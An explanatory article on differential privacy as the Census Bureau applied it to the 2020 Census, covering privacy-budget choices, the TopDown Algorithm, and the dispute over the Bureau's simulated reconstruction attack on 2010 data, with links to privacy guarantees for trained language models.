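# Lessons from the census differential privacy dispute for privacy guarantees in large models

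## What differential privacy promises and what a privacy budget measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of a procedure that turns personal data into something public, such as a statistical table or a trained machine-learning model. A procedure has this property if removing or changing any one person's data would barely change the probability of any output. A number, ε (epsilon), limits how much the probability can change, and the procedure adds enough random noise to stay within that limit. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 Census. Demographers, states and civil rights groups fought over the choice of ε and the noise, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau, banned noise from its statistics. Developers of large language models can train them with the same kind of guarantee.

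Four computer scientists proposed differential privacy at a cryptography conference in 2006. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) restated it in the terms that are now standard. The Census Bureau first used a variant in 2008, for an online mapping tool. For the 2020 Census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy in place of swapping, the exchange of household records between nearby areas, which had been its main protection since 1990.

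### Why tables can expose people

A table of counts contains no names and rarely reveals information about a particular person, but publishing many such tables can. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) reports that the 2010 Census produced about 150 billion statistics from roughly 1.5 billion distinct attributes. Many of those statistics described single census blocks, which had 29 residents on average.

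Every exact statistic is an equation whose unknowns are people's records. Suppose a block has three residents with a mean age of 40 and a median age of 30, and the oldest is 80. The ages must sum to 120, so the remaining resident is 10. A reconstruction attack works back from published tables to individual records this way, and software that solves very large systems of equations has made it practical.

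A reconstructed record lacks a name, but an attacker may find the name elsewhere. In *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) recount how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found patients' names in the 1990s for hospital records that Massachusetts had stripped of them. The records still held birth date, sex and ZIP code, which voter lists also held alongside names and addresses. Many patients had a combination of the three that nobody else shared.

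Title 13 of the US Code requires the Census Bureau to prevent this. Section 9, reproduced on the Bureau's *Title 13* page, forbids any publication from which a reader could identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". Section 8(b) permits aggregate statistics if they do not disclose what a particular respondent reported. An employee who wrongfully discloses such information faces up to five years in prison and a fine. Section 214 caps the fine at $5,000, while the Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* page lists a maximum of $250,000. Neither section 8(b) nor section 9 prescribes a method or a tolerable level of risk. The statute treats identification as a yes-or-no matter, but a real attacker usually has a guess and some degree of confidence in it.

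### The definition

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the idea through a census respondent named Jessie, a 52-year-old woman. The data contain 523 women aged 52, including Jessie, but the count would be 522 if the Bureau had replaced her record with a 60-year-old man's. How much the figure 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what an attacker already knows, and no agency can list what every future attacker will know. Someone who knows everyone else's age learns hers exactly, while a stranger learns almost nothing.

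Differential privacy gets round this by making the procedure random. It sometimes yields 523 and sometimes 521 or 526, with Jessie's record or without it, and the definition limits how far the chance of each result may depend on her record. Formally, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. Neighbours are datasets that differ in one unit of data, here one person's record. M(D) is the output of the procedure when it runs on D. S can be any result an attacker might look for, such as "the count is above 522". Pr stands for probability, and the only chance involved is the procedure's own random draws: the data count as fixed, and the attacker may know everything else about them. The constant e is about 2.718, so e^ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities.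 D and D′ can trade places, which makes the cap work in both directions.

When δ is zero, Kifer and colleagues express the cap as a limit on guessing. If the Bureau uses Jessie's true record instead of replacing it, the odds that an attacker correctly guesses a sensitive fact about her rise by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who would otherwise have had even odds could become up to 73 per cent certain at ε = 1 and over 99 per cent certain at ε = 5. These are worst-case limits, and the typical output gives an attacker less.

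δ (delta) is a small allowance by which the limit may fail. It bounds the probability of a total failure, meaning an output that could not have occurred without the person's record. A procedure that published one complete record, picked at random from n records, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners set δ well below 1/n. Many procedures, including those that add noise from a bell curve, can never fail totally. Kifer and colleagues point out that people often mistake δ for the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε.

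### A noisy count

Suppose a block has 23 residents. Dwork and colleagues show that the agency can publish this count with ε-differential privacy, and no δ, by adding a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by one, which shifts the curve by one and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

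The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, which is a fair measure of the typical error. At ε = 1 it is about 1.4, so the published figure will usually be within a person or two of 23. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, so the block might appear to have 9 residents or 37.

| ε | Cap on the ratio, e^ε | Typical error of the count | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
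| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.3 | 99.3% |

The size of the noise does not depend on the size of the count. An error of 14 badly distorts the count for a block of 23 people but is negligible for a town of 23,000. Much of the census dispute follows from this, because people who study or govern small places and small groups lose the most accuracy.

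A noisy count can also come out as 22.6, or as minus 2 for a nearly empty block. The agency may round it, raise negative values to zero or adjust it so that blocks add up to their county total. None of this post-processing weakens the privacy guarantee, because it doesn't use the confidential records. For the same reason, an attacker can't learn more than the original limit allows by doing computations on the published figures. Post-processing can still affect accuracy. For example, raising every negative count to zero pushes up the average for nearly empty blocks.

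### The unit and the budget

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the privacy unit, which is the data that may differ between D and D′. The unit may be a person's census record or, for a language model, a text sequence, a document or everything one user wrote. The guarantee weakens as the information to be protected spreads over more units. Dwork and colleagues showed that a procedure with ε = 1 for each person guarantees only ε = 4 for facts about a household of four taken together, which means the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55.

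The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ. The Census Bureau published the exact national population, 331,449,281, which would reveal the removal of a record, so its guarantee compares datasets in which one record has been replaced by another. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with a given ε for adding or removing a record may have up to twice that ε for replacing one.

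Privacy losses also add up over releases, which is called composition. If an agency publishes two tables, each at ε = 0.5, together they satisfy ε = 1. Some rule like this is necessary because noise averages out over repeated answers. Suppose the agency answered the same question about the block of 23 a hundred times, each time with fresh noise at ε = 1. The average of the answers would have a typical error of only 0.14, so anyone could work out the true count. Under composition, the hundred answers together have ε = 100.

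Composition lets an organisation set a privacy budget, which is the total privacy loss it allows across everything it releases. With a budget of ε = 1 and a single count to publish, the error is 1.4. If ten counts about the same people share the budget equally, each gets 0.1 and its error is 14. The budget therefore limits both the detail and the accuracy of what is published, and those who divide it decide which users get good figures. Older methods have no comparable way to track total privacy loss. For example, withholding small cells may protect each of two tables separately but fail when somebody combines them.

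The Census Bureau tracked its privacy budget with another parameter, ρ (rho), from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. While ε caps the ratio between the two output distributions at every output, ρ limits a family of averages of the gap between them, and one value of ρ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe the choice as practical in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, because bell-curve noise gave substantially more accurate tables and ρ suits the accounting for such noise.

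### A relative promise, and how to test it

Differential privacy promises that using a person's record lets others learn little more about that person than they could have learned without it. They may still learn something about the person from the output. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to smoke. A study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, so the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The conclusion may hurt her, but the attacker would have reached it even if she had stayed out of the study.

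Kifer and colleagues argue that this distinction matters, even though an insurer who raises Alice's premium does so either way, because a rule against all unwelcome inferences would forbid statistics altogether. They cite a cancer study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972. We can learn something from its findings about every smoker born since, but the study cannot have breached the privacy of people who did not yet exist. Their argument seems right for large populations but is less reassuring for a block of five people who share a trait. There, a fact about the group is a fact about each member, and the guarantee for all five together is five times weaker than for one. Software vendors also tend to claim more than the definition supports. NIST, the US standards agency, introduced its 2025 guidelines on evaluating such guarantees with the example of a vendor who says that re-identification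 will be impossible.

The relative promise limits how well an attacker can do on a specific test. The attacker sees the output, knows the procedure and every other record, and must say whether one particular record was in the data. This is membership inference in its strongest form. The true positive rate is how often the attacker says yes when the record was in the data, and the false positive rate is how often the attacker says yes when it was not. An attacker who always says yes scores 100 per cent on both, so a true positive rate is meaningful only at a given false positive rate, preferably a low one. When δ is zero, the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate. At ε = 1, an attacker with a 1 per cent false positive rate therefore detects at most about 2.7 per cent of the records that were in the data.

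The parameter μ (mu), from Gaussian differential privacy, describes this whole trade-off in a single number. Kulynych explains in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that under a guarantee of μ, the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling from a single draw which of two bell curves it came from, when both have a standard deviation of one and their centres are μ apart. Based on the figures tabulated by Kulynych and Honkela (2026) in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, an attacker with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent detects at most 3.4 per cent of records at μ = 0.5, about 9 per cent at μ = 1 and 37 per cent at μ = 2.

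The choice of parameter can considerably change the bound on an attack's success. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analysed an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard method, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. They found that no attack with a false positive rate of 10 per cent could exceed a true positive rate of 61 per cent. A single (ε, δ) pair for the same training run would have given a limit of 99.95 per cent. They also found that μ fits the TopDown Algorithm, which added noise to the 2020 Census tables, so the same parameter can be used for published tables and trained models.

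The two settings differ more in what they release. People use census figures directly, to draw electoral districts or distribute money, and an error in a figure concerns a particular place and population. A training run produces a very long list of model parameters. Hardly anyone inspects them, but by the post-processing rule the guarantee also covers any text the model later generates from them.

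For both tables and models, the mathematics does not answer three questions. The first is how to set the guarantee, including which unit it covers and how large a privacy loss to accept. Dwork and colleagues left that choice to policy from the start. The second is how to explain the guarantee to people who will never read the inequality and may mistake a relative promise for an absolute one. The third is how to govern it: who may set the limit on privacy loss, who checks that the procedure stays within that limit, and who has the power to abandon it.

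## How the Census Bureau chose its privacy budget

The Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP) set the privacy budget for the 2020 Census. Its members were all senior career executives, according to *New DAS Phase*, a Bureau newsletter from early 2021. DSEP decided how much privacy loss to allow in total, how to divide it among tables and areas, and which figures to publish without noise. According to Abowd and Hawes, when DSEP approved the 2010 Census publications, it recorded that small block populations posed a "real" problem for disclosure avoidance that deserved attention in planning for 2020. In 2017 the Bureau decided that its older methods would not protect the next census against known attacks.

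### Theory and practice

The theory came from economics, in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2019). The paper treated privacy and accuracy as goods that compete for one resource, the information in the confidential data. John Abowd worked at both the Census Bureau and Cornell University. The paper's rule is to add privacy until the marginal benefit of more privacy equals the marginal loss from reduced accuracy.

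At some point, raising ε further should no longer be worth the extra exposure, because each increase improves accuracy less. For a single count with Laplace noise, moving ε from 1 to 2 cuts the typical error from 1.4 people to 0.7, while moving it from 10 to 11 cuts the error only from 0.14 to 0.13. Both moves multiply the cap on the probability ratio by about 2.7.

A market can't reach that point, because everyone uses the same published tables and everyone in the census gets the same guarantee. An agency would have to estimate how much all these people together value privacy and accuracy. An earlier working paper, *Revisiting the Economics of Privacy*, tried this with survey data for statistics on income and health, and warned that too much privacy protection reduces public welfare. In *Vital statistics*, a Terry College of Business article about the research, Schmutte also worried that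 a small but vocal group might lead policymakers to overemphasise privacy. The article reported that the Bureau was putting the framework into effect for 2020, but Abowd and Schmutte concluded that further progress required a better understanding of what people would pay for privacy and accuracy.

In practice, DSEP's instructions generally set a minimum level of usefulness and asked for the smallest privacy loss that would reach it. Abowd and colleagues, who designed the 2020 system, write that the typical goal is the greatest accuracy for a given privacy loss. The Bureau also started from a minimum level of usefulness for the more detailed tables that followed. Part of the reason, according to *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023), is that most of the feedback the Bureau received was about data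 quality, not confidentiality.

This makes ε the result of a search rather than a limit fixed in advance. Unless the algorithm improves, each new demand for accuracy must either raise the total privacy loss or make some other figure less accurate. The result matches Abowd and Schmutte's optimum only if the accuracy targets happen to fall where marginal cost equals marginal benefit, and checking that would require the knowledge of public preferences that they found missing. DSEP did have some evidence about privacy. For the later tables, for example, staff gave it the results of a test attack on trial output. But the designers describe no fixed ceiling on privacy loss that would have stopped the search.

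### How the TopDown Algorithm works

The TopDown Algorithm converts the Bureau's edited census records into an artificial set of records, which the Bureau's ordinary software then tabulates. That software accepts only whole records, so the algorithm's counts of people can't be negative or fractional. Much of the algorithm's complexity comes from this requirement.

The algorithm first turns the confidential records into counts. For the redistricting tables, which states use to draw electoral districts, it sorts people by type of residence (a household or one of seven kinds of group quarters, such as prisons and student housing), whether they are of voting age, whether they are Hispanic, and race (63 combinations). That gives 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 kinds of person. The algorithm counts each kind in each of the 5,892,698 blocks that could have residents, which produces almost 12 billion counts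 for 331 million people, so nearly all the counts are zero.

The algorithm then computes the answers to a set of queries for every area at six levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block). The queries include the total population, the counts by race, the counts by voting age and the count in each of the 2,016 cells. The algorithm adds a random whole number, drawn from a discrete version of the bell curve, to each answer. The results are called noisy measurements, and the privacy accounting covers only this step. Everyone lives in one area at each level, so the privacy losses at the six levels add up. Different counties contain different people, so each county can use the full share of the privacy budget assigned to the county level.

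Measuring every geographic level, instead of measuring only blocks and adding them up, makes block counts noisier but counts for large areas far more accurate. Abowd and colleagues show this with a simplified example in which the only query is total population and the budget is ρ = 1/2. If blocks get the whole budget, the noise in each block has a variance of 1. These variances add up when the blocks are summed, so the national total has a variance of 5,892,698, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. If the six levels share the budget equally, the count for every area at every level has a variance of 6, or a typical error of about 2.4 people.

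Post-processing then works from the top down. The algorithm finds the national table that has no negative cells and best fits the noisy measurements, giving more weight to those with less noise, and rounds it to whole numbers. It then fits the state tables, which must add up to the fixed national table. It fits the counties within each state in the same way, then tracts, block groups and blocks. From states down to block groups, it fits total populations before the details, because fitting everything at once had distorted the totals.

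The invariants also enter at this stage. DSEP chose three kinds of figure to publish exactly:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block

The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The other two are counts of addresses, which the Bureau already shares with local governments so that they can correct its address list. The people living at those addresses still get protection. In 2010, swapping had left the total and voting-age populations of every block unchanged, so in 2020 users lost the exact block populations they were used to.

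Making a figure invariant amounts to unlimited privacy loss for that figure, and the Bureau's budget doesn't count this loss. Cumings-Menon and colleagues give the example of a block with no occupied nursing home, where anyone who knows that a certain person lives on the block can infer that the person isn't in a nursing home.

Finally, the algorithm converts the block tables into a file with one record for each person and one for each housing unit. Because it processes people and housing separately, some blocks end up with occupied homes and no residents.

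Post-processing raises the counts of near-empty blocks, so larger blocks must lose people to keep the totals right. When the designers ran the final settings on 2010 data, blocks with no residents gained 2.7 people on average, and half of the blocks with 1,000 or more people lost at least 26.

### Why the Bureau tuned it on 2010 data

The Bureau tuned the algorithm's many settings on the 2010 Census. Running the algorithm on the 2020 records to see which settings gave good tables would have broken the privacy guarantee. If staff gave counties more budget after seeing that one county's 2020 figure came out badly, the published settings would carry information about that county's records, and the privacy accounting would not include it. For earlier censuses, the Bureau had tuned swapping on the same data it was protecting, and rejected swaps that did not meet its accuracy standards.

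The 2010 data also let the public take part. From October 2019, the Bureau released demonstration data, which were 2010 records processed with the then-current version of the algorithm. Users could compare these with the published 2010 tables, but the comparison was imperfect because the tables contained errors from swapping. The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* explains that staff tuned the system against unswapped 2010 data but could not publish those comparisons because they would have revealed how the secret swapping worked.

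The separation was not complete, because staff compared the finished 2020 file with the confidential records to look for unacceptable errors. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that this review did not strictly follow the rules of formal privacy. It flagged no such errors in the redistricting data. The method also assumes that settings that suit 2010 will suit 2020, although the Bureau redrew its blocks between the two censuses and cut their number from 11.1 million to 8.1 million.

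### How the budget rose

The Bureau released five sets of demonstration data before it fixed the production settings for the redistricting tables.

| Release | Total in the Bureau's accounts | ε for persons + housing | ε if converted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ε = 6 | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| May 2020 | ε = 6 | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| September 2020 | ρ = 0.1885 | 4.0 + 0.5 | 4.36 |
| November 2020 | ρ = 0.1885 | 4.0 + 0.5 | 4.36 |
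| April 2021, old budget | ρ = 0.1885 | 4.0 + 0.5 | 4.36 |
| April 2021, new budget | ρ = 1.095 | 10.3 + 1.9 = 12.2 | 11.14 |
| June 2021, production | ρ = 2.63 | 17.14 + 2.47 = 19.61 | 17.44 |

The first two releases used noise that satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. From September 2020 the Bureau used bell-curve noise and measured privacy loss in ρ, so the later ε values are converted from ρ at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau's own documents give different figures for the early housing budget. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives 0.5 for all four early releases, while the designers' paper gives 2 for the first two.

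Early users had complained about distortions from post-processing, so the Bureau held the budget roughly constant until November 2020 so that any improvement between releases had to come from the algorithm. As a result, users spent more than a year judging data that the Bureau later described as "tuned" to privacy and not to accurate redistricting. Many told the Bureau that the November 2020 data still had unacceptably high errors in the tables they relied on. The Bureau replied that the fixed budget was the cause and that future releases would have a larger one.

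The Bureau raised ρ to 1.095 to meet an accuracy target for redistricting. In at least 95 per cent of areas with 500 people or more, the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the confidential count. The Bureau set this target with redistricting specialists, civil rights organisations and the Justice Department. The largest group's share matters because the Voting Rights Act protects the ability of sufficiently large and compact minorities to elect representatives of their choice. The threshold was 500 people because most redistricting happens in jurisdictions of 2,500 people or fewer, which would have at most 500 people per district if divided into five equal districts, and a place with only 500 people is unlikely to have districts. Staff could not know the new districts in advance, so they tested the target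 on block groups, towns and other existing areas.

The Bureau then searched for the smallest budget that met the target. For each level of geography, it first gave every other level an unlimited budget and found how much that level needed. It then imposed these limits one level at a time, starting with the nation, and increased the budgets in proportion until the result met the target again. Every trial had to process the whole country down to the block. The search took more than 600 runs, from December 2020 to early April 2021, and ended at a budget of ρ = 1.095.

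The Bureau made the second increase for a different group of users. Redistricting requires accurate race and ethnicity figures for small areas, while the Bureau's annual population estimates require accurate totals and ages for counties and tracts. Because the Bureau had aimed its search at redistricting, it had relatively neglected counties and tracts. In the month after the April release, it received 48 detailed comments and recommendations from two advisory committees. DSEP met for four and a half hours in total between June 3 and June 8, 2021, and the Bureau announced the result the next day (Census Bureau, 2021).

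According to that announcement, the changes responded to specific complaints. Users wanted more accurate race and ethnicity figures at many levels, population figures for towns and tracts, and housing occupancy rates, and DSEP added budget for all of these. Users had also found that figures for tribal areas had become less accurate, and that errors differed between racially mixed and more uniform places. Staff addressed these problems mainly by changing the algorithm. Tribal areas often cross county and state lines, as the Navajo Nation does, so their totals had to combine many pieces, each with its own noise. Staff revised the internal geography so that such areas needed fewer pieces. DSEP refused one request, for nearly perfect block data, because no working disclosure avoidance system could have met it.

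The final settings exceeded the redistricting target. The original target was to meet the 5-point standard for areas with at least 500 people. On 2010 data, the settings met it for towns and similar places with at least about 200 people and for block groups with at least about 450. The data were also reliable for all 73 redistricting cases the Justice Department had supplied.

The announced 19.61 is larger than the Bureau's own accounts required. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced it to the sum of two rounded figures, 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing. The Bureau's budget document gives 17.44 for the two together. A simple conversion, slightly looser than the Bureau's, shows where the difference comes from:

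ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

When δ is small, the square-root term is the largest part of ε, so converting two values of ρ separately and adding the results gives a larger ε than adding them first and converting once. The square root is also why ρ grew fourteenfold between November 2020 and June 2021 while ε, converted from the combined ρ, only quadrupled. Terada and colleagues argue that either ε figure makes the guarantee look much weaker than it is.

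### Where the budget went

DSEP approved both the total budget and its allocation. Staff divided the persons budget among the levels of geography, then among the queries at each level.

| Level | Share, April 2021 | ρ, April 2021 | Share, production | ρ, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| State | 14.9% | 0.16 | 35.1% | 0.90 |
| County | 7.6% | 0.08 | 10.9% | 0.28 |
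| Tract | 5.0% | 0.05 | 16.8% | 0.43 |
| Block group | 16.8% | 0.18 | 30.6% | 0.78 |
| Block | 50.7% | 0.53 | 4.0% | 0.10 |

In the April version, block-level queries took about half of the persons budget. Counties received 78/1024 of it, and the query for a county's total population received 342/1024 of the county share. Multiplying the two gives

342/1024 × 78/1024 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 per cent of the persons budget of 1.05, which is ρ ≈ 0.027. In the designers' scheme, a query with budget ρ gets noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ, here about 6.1 people. The average size of such noise is 4.9 people, which agrees with the error of about 5 people per county that the Bureau reported for this version.

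In production, the county total received 8.3 per cent of a larger budget, or ρ ≈ 0.21. This reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the average error to about 1.7, close to the 1.75 the designers measured on 2010 data.

The state level received a share of the budget even though state populations were invariants and needed none. Over nine-tenths of that share went to a query that divided a state's population between its tribal areas and the rest. That query used almost a third of the whole persons budget, and its noise was only about one person.

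The block share fell from half to 4 per cent, and the ρ allotted to blocks fell by four-fifths even though the total more than doubled. Abowd and colleagues note that the block share largely determines how well the system hides where a person lives, so this protection improved in June while the overall guarantee weakened. The total alone would not show the improvement. The measurement of a block's total population received so little budget that its noise had a standard deviation of about 89 people, yet published block totals were off by only about 5 on average. Most of that accuracy must come from post-processing, which uses the finer measurements, forbids negative cells and makes blocks add up to their block group.

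After the release, the designers also measured how much a slightly larger budget would have improved accuracy. Raising the persons budget by 10 per cent, from 2.56 to 2.81, reduced errors by roughly 3 per cent. The average error in a block's population, for example, fell from 4.85 people to 4.69. This improvement is the marginal benefit in Abowd and Schmutte's theory, or at least part of it, measured in people. No one had measured how much privacy the public would give up for it.

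### The budgets of the later tables

The redistricting budget covered only the first tables. The Bureau also planned to publish the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File in May 2023, with details such as exact age, family relationships and home ownership. This file distinguishes more than 1.2 million kinds of person in each block, compared with 2,016 in the redistricting tables. DSEP again chose the settings, after two rounds of demonstration data based on the 2010 census, in March and August 2022. Staff collected accuracy targets from users and looked for the smallest budget that would meet them.

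| Part of the file | ρ |
|---|---|
| Households | 7.70 |
| Persons | 4.96 |
| Published measures of error | 0.70 |

The last row arises because an average error is itself a statistic about confidential data. Publishing how far the tables were from the true counts therefore used some of the privacy budget, and the Bureau added noise to those measures too.

The new file carried over the six redistricting tables unchanged, as the Census Bureau noted when it announced the settings, so republishing them caused no further privacy loss. Adding the three new budgets together, as the Bureau did with the budgets for persons and housing in 2021, gives about ρ = 13.4, five times the redistricting budget. Including the redistricting tables brings the total to about 16. The figure of 19.61 that dominated the public argument described about a sixth of the privacy loss from these two sets of tables.

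For another set of tables, which covered detailed racial and ethnic groups, the Census Bureau set targets for the uncertainty in the counts. It published fewer breakdowns for smaller groups and withheld some figures altogether.

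## The case for formal privacy, and the dispute over the reconstruction attack

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because its scientists concluded that swapping no longer protected people. They based their case on a general argument about methods and on an attack they simulated on the Bureau's 2010 tables. Critics mostly disputed the attack.

### Protection that outsiders can inspect

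For the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau looked for households that stood out from their neighbours, especially in small blocks, and swapped those more often. It swapped each with a household of the same size, and with the same number of adults, in a nearby area. According to Abowd and Hawes, the Bureau kept even the definition of "nearby" vague because it considered it confidential. Publishing the settings would have weakened the protection, but without them users could not estimate how far swapping had distorted a figure, and outsiders could not judge how well it protected anyone.

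An agency using differential privacy can publish its source code and every setting, and needs to keep secret only the random numbers it drew, as Abowd and colleagues point out in their paper on the TopDown Algorithm. Anyone can then check the mathematics, look for errors in the code and calculate how much noise a figure is likely to contain. Outsiders still have to trust that the agency ran the published code on the real records, but with swapping they had to trust the method as well.

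The scientists also wanted protection that would last. The National Archives will release the 2020 records on 1 April 2092, and until then an attacker could combine any new table with older ones to expose someone. Under differential privacy, further processing of published data adds no privacy loss, and the losses from separate releases can be added up. The Bureau can therefore keep one account of privacy loss for all 72 years, which Abowd and Hawes compare to double-entry bookkeeping. Older methods can fail suddenly. If an agency withholds some cells of a table and an attacker later learns one, the attacker may work out many of the others.

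The 2010 rules were also inconsistent. After swapping, the Bureau had a file with one record for each of 308,745,538 people. It considered this file too revealing to publish, so it released only a 10 per cent sample with further protections, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables from the same file for single blocks, some with one resident. These rules are consistent only if nobody can reconstruct the records from the tables. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct the records almost completely if an agency publishes enough independent statistics accurately enough. Abowd and Schmutte wrote that this theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods agencies typically used.

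Researchers had already shown in 2008 that they could tell from a study's published genetic frequencies whether a particular person had taken part. Within weeks, the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such statistics unless participants had consented to their release.

Bureau scientists Abowd and Hawes also cite a 2020 review by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, to support their view that equation-solving software and large outside databases had made swapping and aggregation obsolete. The review came a year before the most influential criticism of the Bureau's experiment, so it can't settle that dispute.

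### Rebuilding the 2010 records

The Bureau's staff tested whether the theorem mattered in practice. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. The staff took 34 published tables, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts, which contained about 5 billion of the 150 billion statistics from that census. The tables covered each person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. They used Gurobi, a commercial equation-solving program, to find whole records that fitted all the counts for a block or tract.

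One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, of whom 12 were Black, four were White and none were Hispanic. Separate tables of its White and Black residents by sex and age show that the White residents were a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. The block had only one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can learn the race on his record.

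For each block, the tables give the numbers of men and of women at each single year of age up to 21, and in age bands, mostly of two to five years, after that. An attacker therefore has to work out only race and Hispanic origin.

The program stops at the first solution it finds. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau's team tested this by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. The share was zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Nationwide, no other solution could differ from the team's in more than 20.1 per cent of records.

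These calculations use age bands and only public tables, so an attacker could repeat them. Adding tables reduces the number of possible solutions. When the team left out two tables on race, the number of people in blocks with a single solution fell by 14.3 million. Muralidhar's objection is right about exact ages above 21, which the block tables don't give, but it fails in most blocks for sex, age band, race and Hispanic origin.

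The treatment of age also explains why the Bureau's figures seemed to change so much. In early accounts, 46.48 per cent of reconstructed records matched a confidential census record on all five attributes, including exact age. *Equitable differential privacy* reports an early figure of 70.98 per cent when ages could differ by up to one year. In the later account, the exact match rate was almost the same, 46.6 per cent, but 91.9 per cent of records matched when age only had to fall in the right band. This second rate was lower, 74.0 per cent, in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau had concentrated its swapping.

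### Putting names to the records

Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argue in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) that reconstructing a record is different from identifying the person behind it. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) treats an attack as two steps, recovering a record and linking it to a person, each with its own success rate. The Bureau's scientists accept this distinction, and Abowd and Hawes write that reconstruction is not in itself a disclosure.

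The team therefore simulated the second step. They gave the attacker a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and linked each person on it to a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age. The attacker then assumed the person had the race and Hispanic origin on that record. The team counted a match as correct if every detail agreed with the person's confidential census record.

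They used two lists. The first combined files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial vendors between 2009 and 2011. It was poor, since only 37 per cent of the usable entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The second list took the same information from the census itself and represented an attacker with excellent data.

The Bureau had published earlier results in court filings. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) quotes the rates for an attacker using commercial data, who found a match for 45 per cent of the population and was right 38 per cent of the time. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) gives the figures for census-quality data.

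| Account | Attacker's list | Matches | Correct matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Commercial | about 139 million | about 52 million | 38% |
| Early | Census-quality | 238 million | about 180 million | 76% |
| Later | Commercial | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| Later | Census-quality | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

The number of people re-identified ranges from about 52 million to 209 million, depending mostly on what the attacker already knew.

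### How well would guessing do?

Ruggles and Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks and filled them with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. When they drew new people at random and looked for them in the blocks, the block contained someone of the same sex and exact age in 52.6 per cent of cases. They also calculated that giving everyone the most common race and Hispanic origin in their block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 40.9 per cent, not far below the Bureau's 46.48 per cent.

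Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The match rate in large blocks was three times that in small ones, although reconstruction should work best where there are few people. Ruggles and Van Riper also cited a Bureau test in which swapping half of all households lowered the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent. They expected a similar result if the Bureau swapped everyone.

The simulation has a flaw, however, and chance can't explain all the matches. The simulation counts a random draw as a match if anyone in the block fits, so one resident can match several draws, whereas Abowd and colleagues removed each record once they had matched it. Their later test of swapping half of all housing units also had a larger effect, reducing exact matches from 46.6 to 32.7 per cent.

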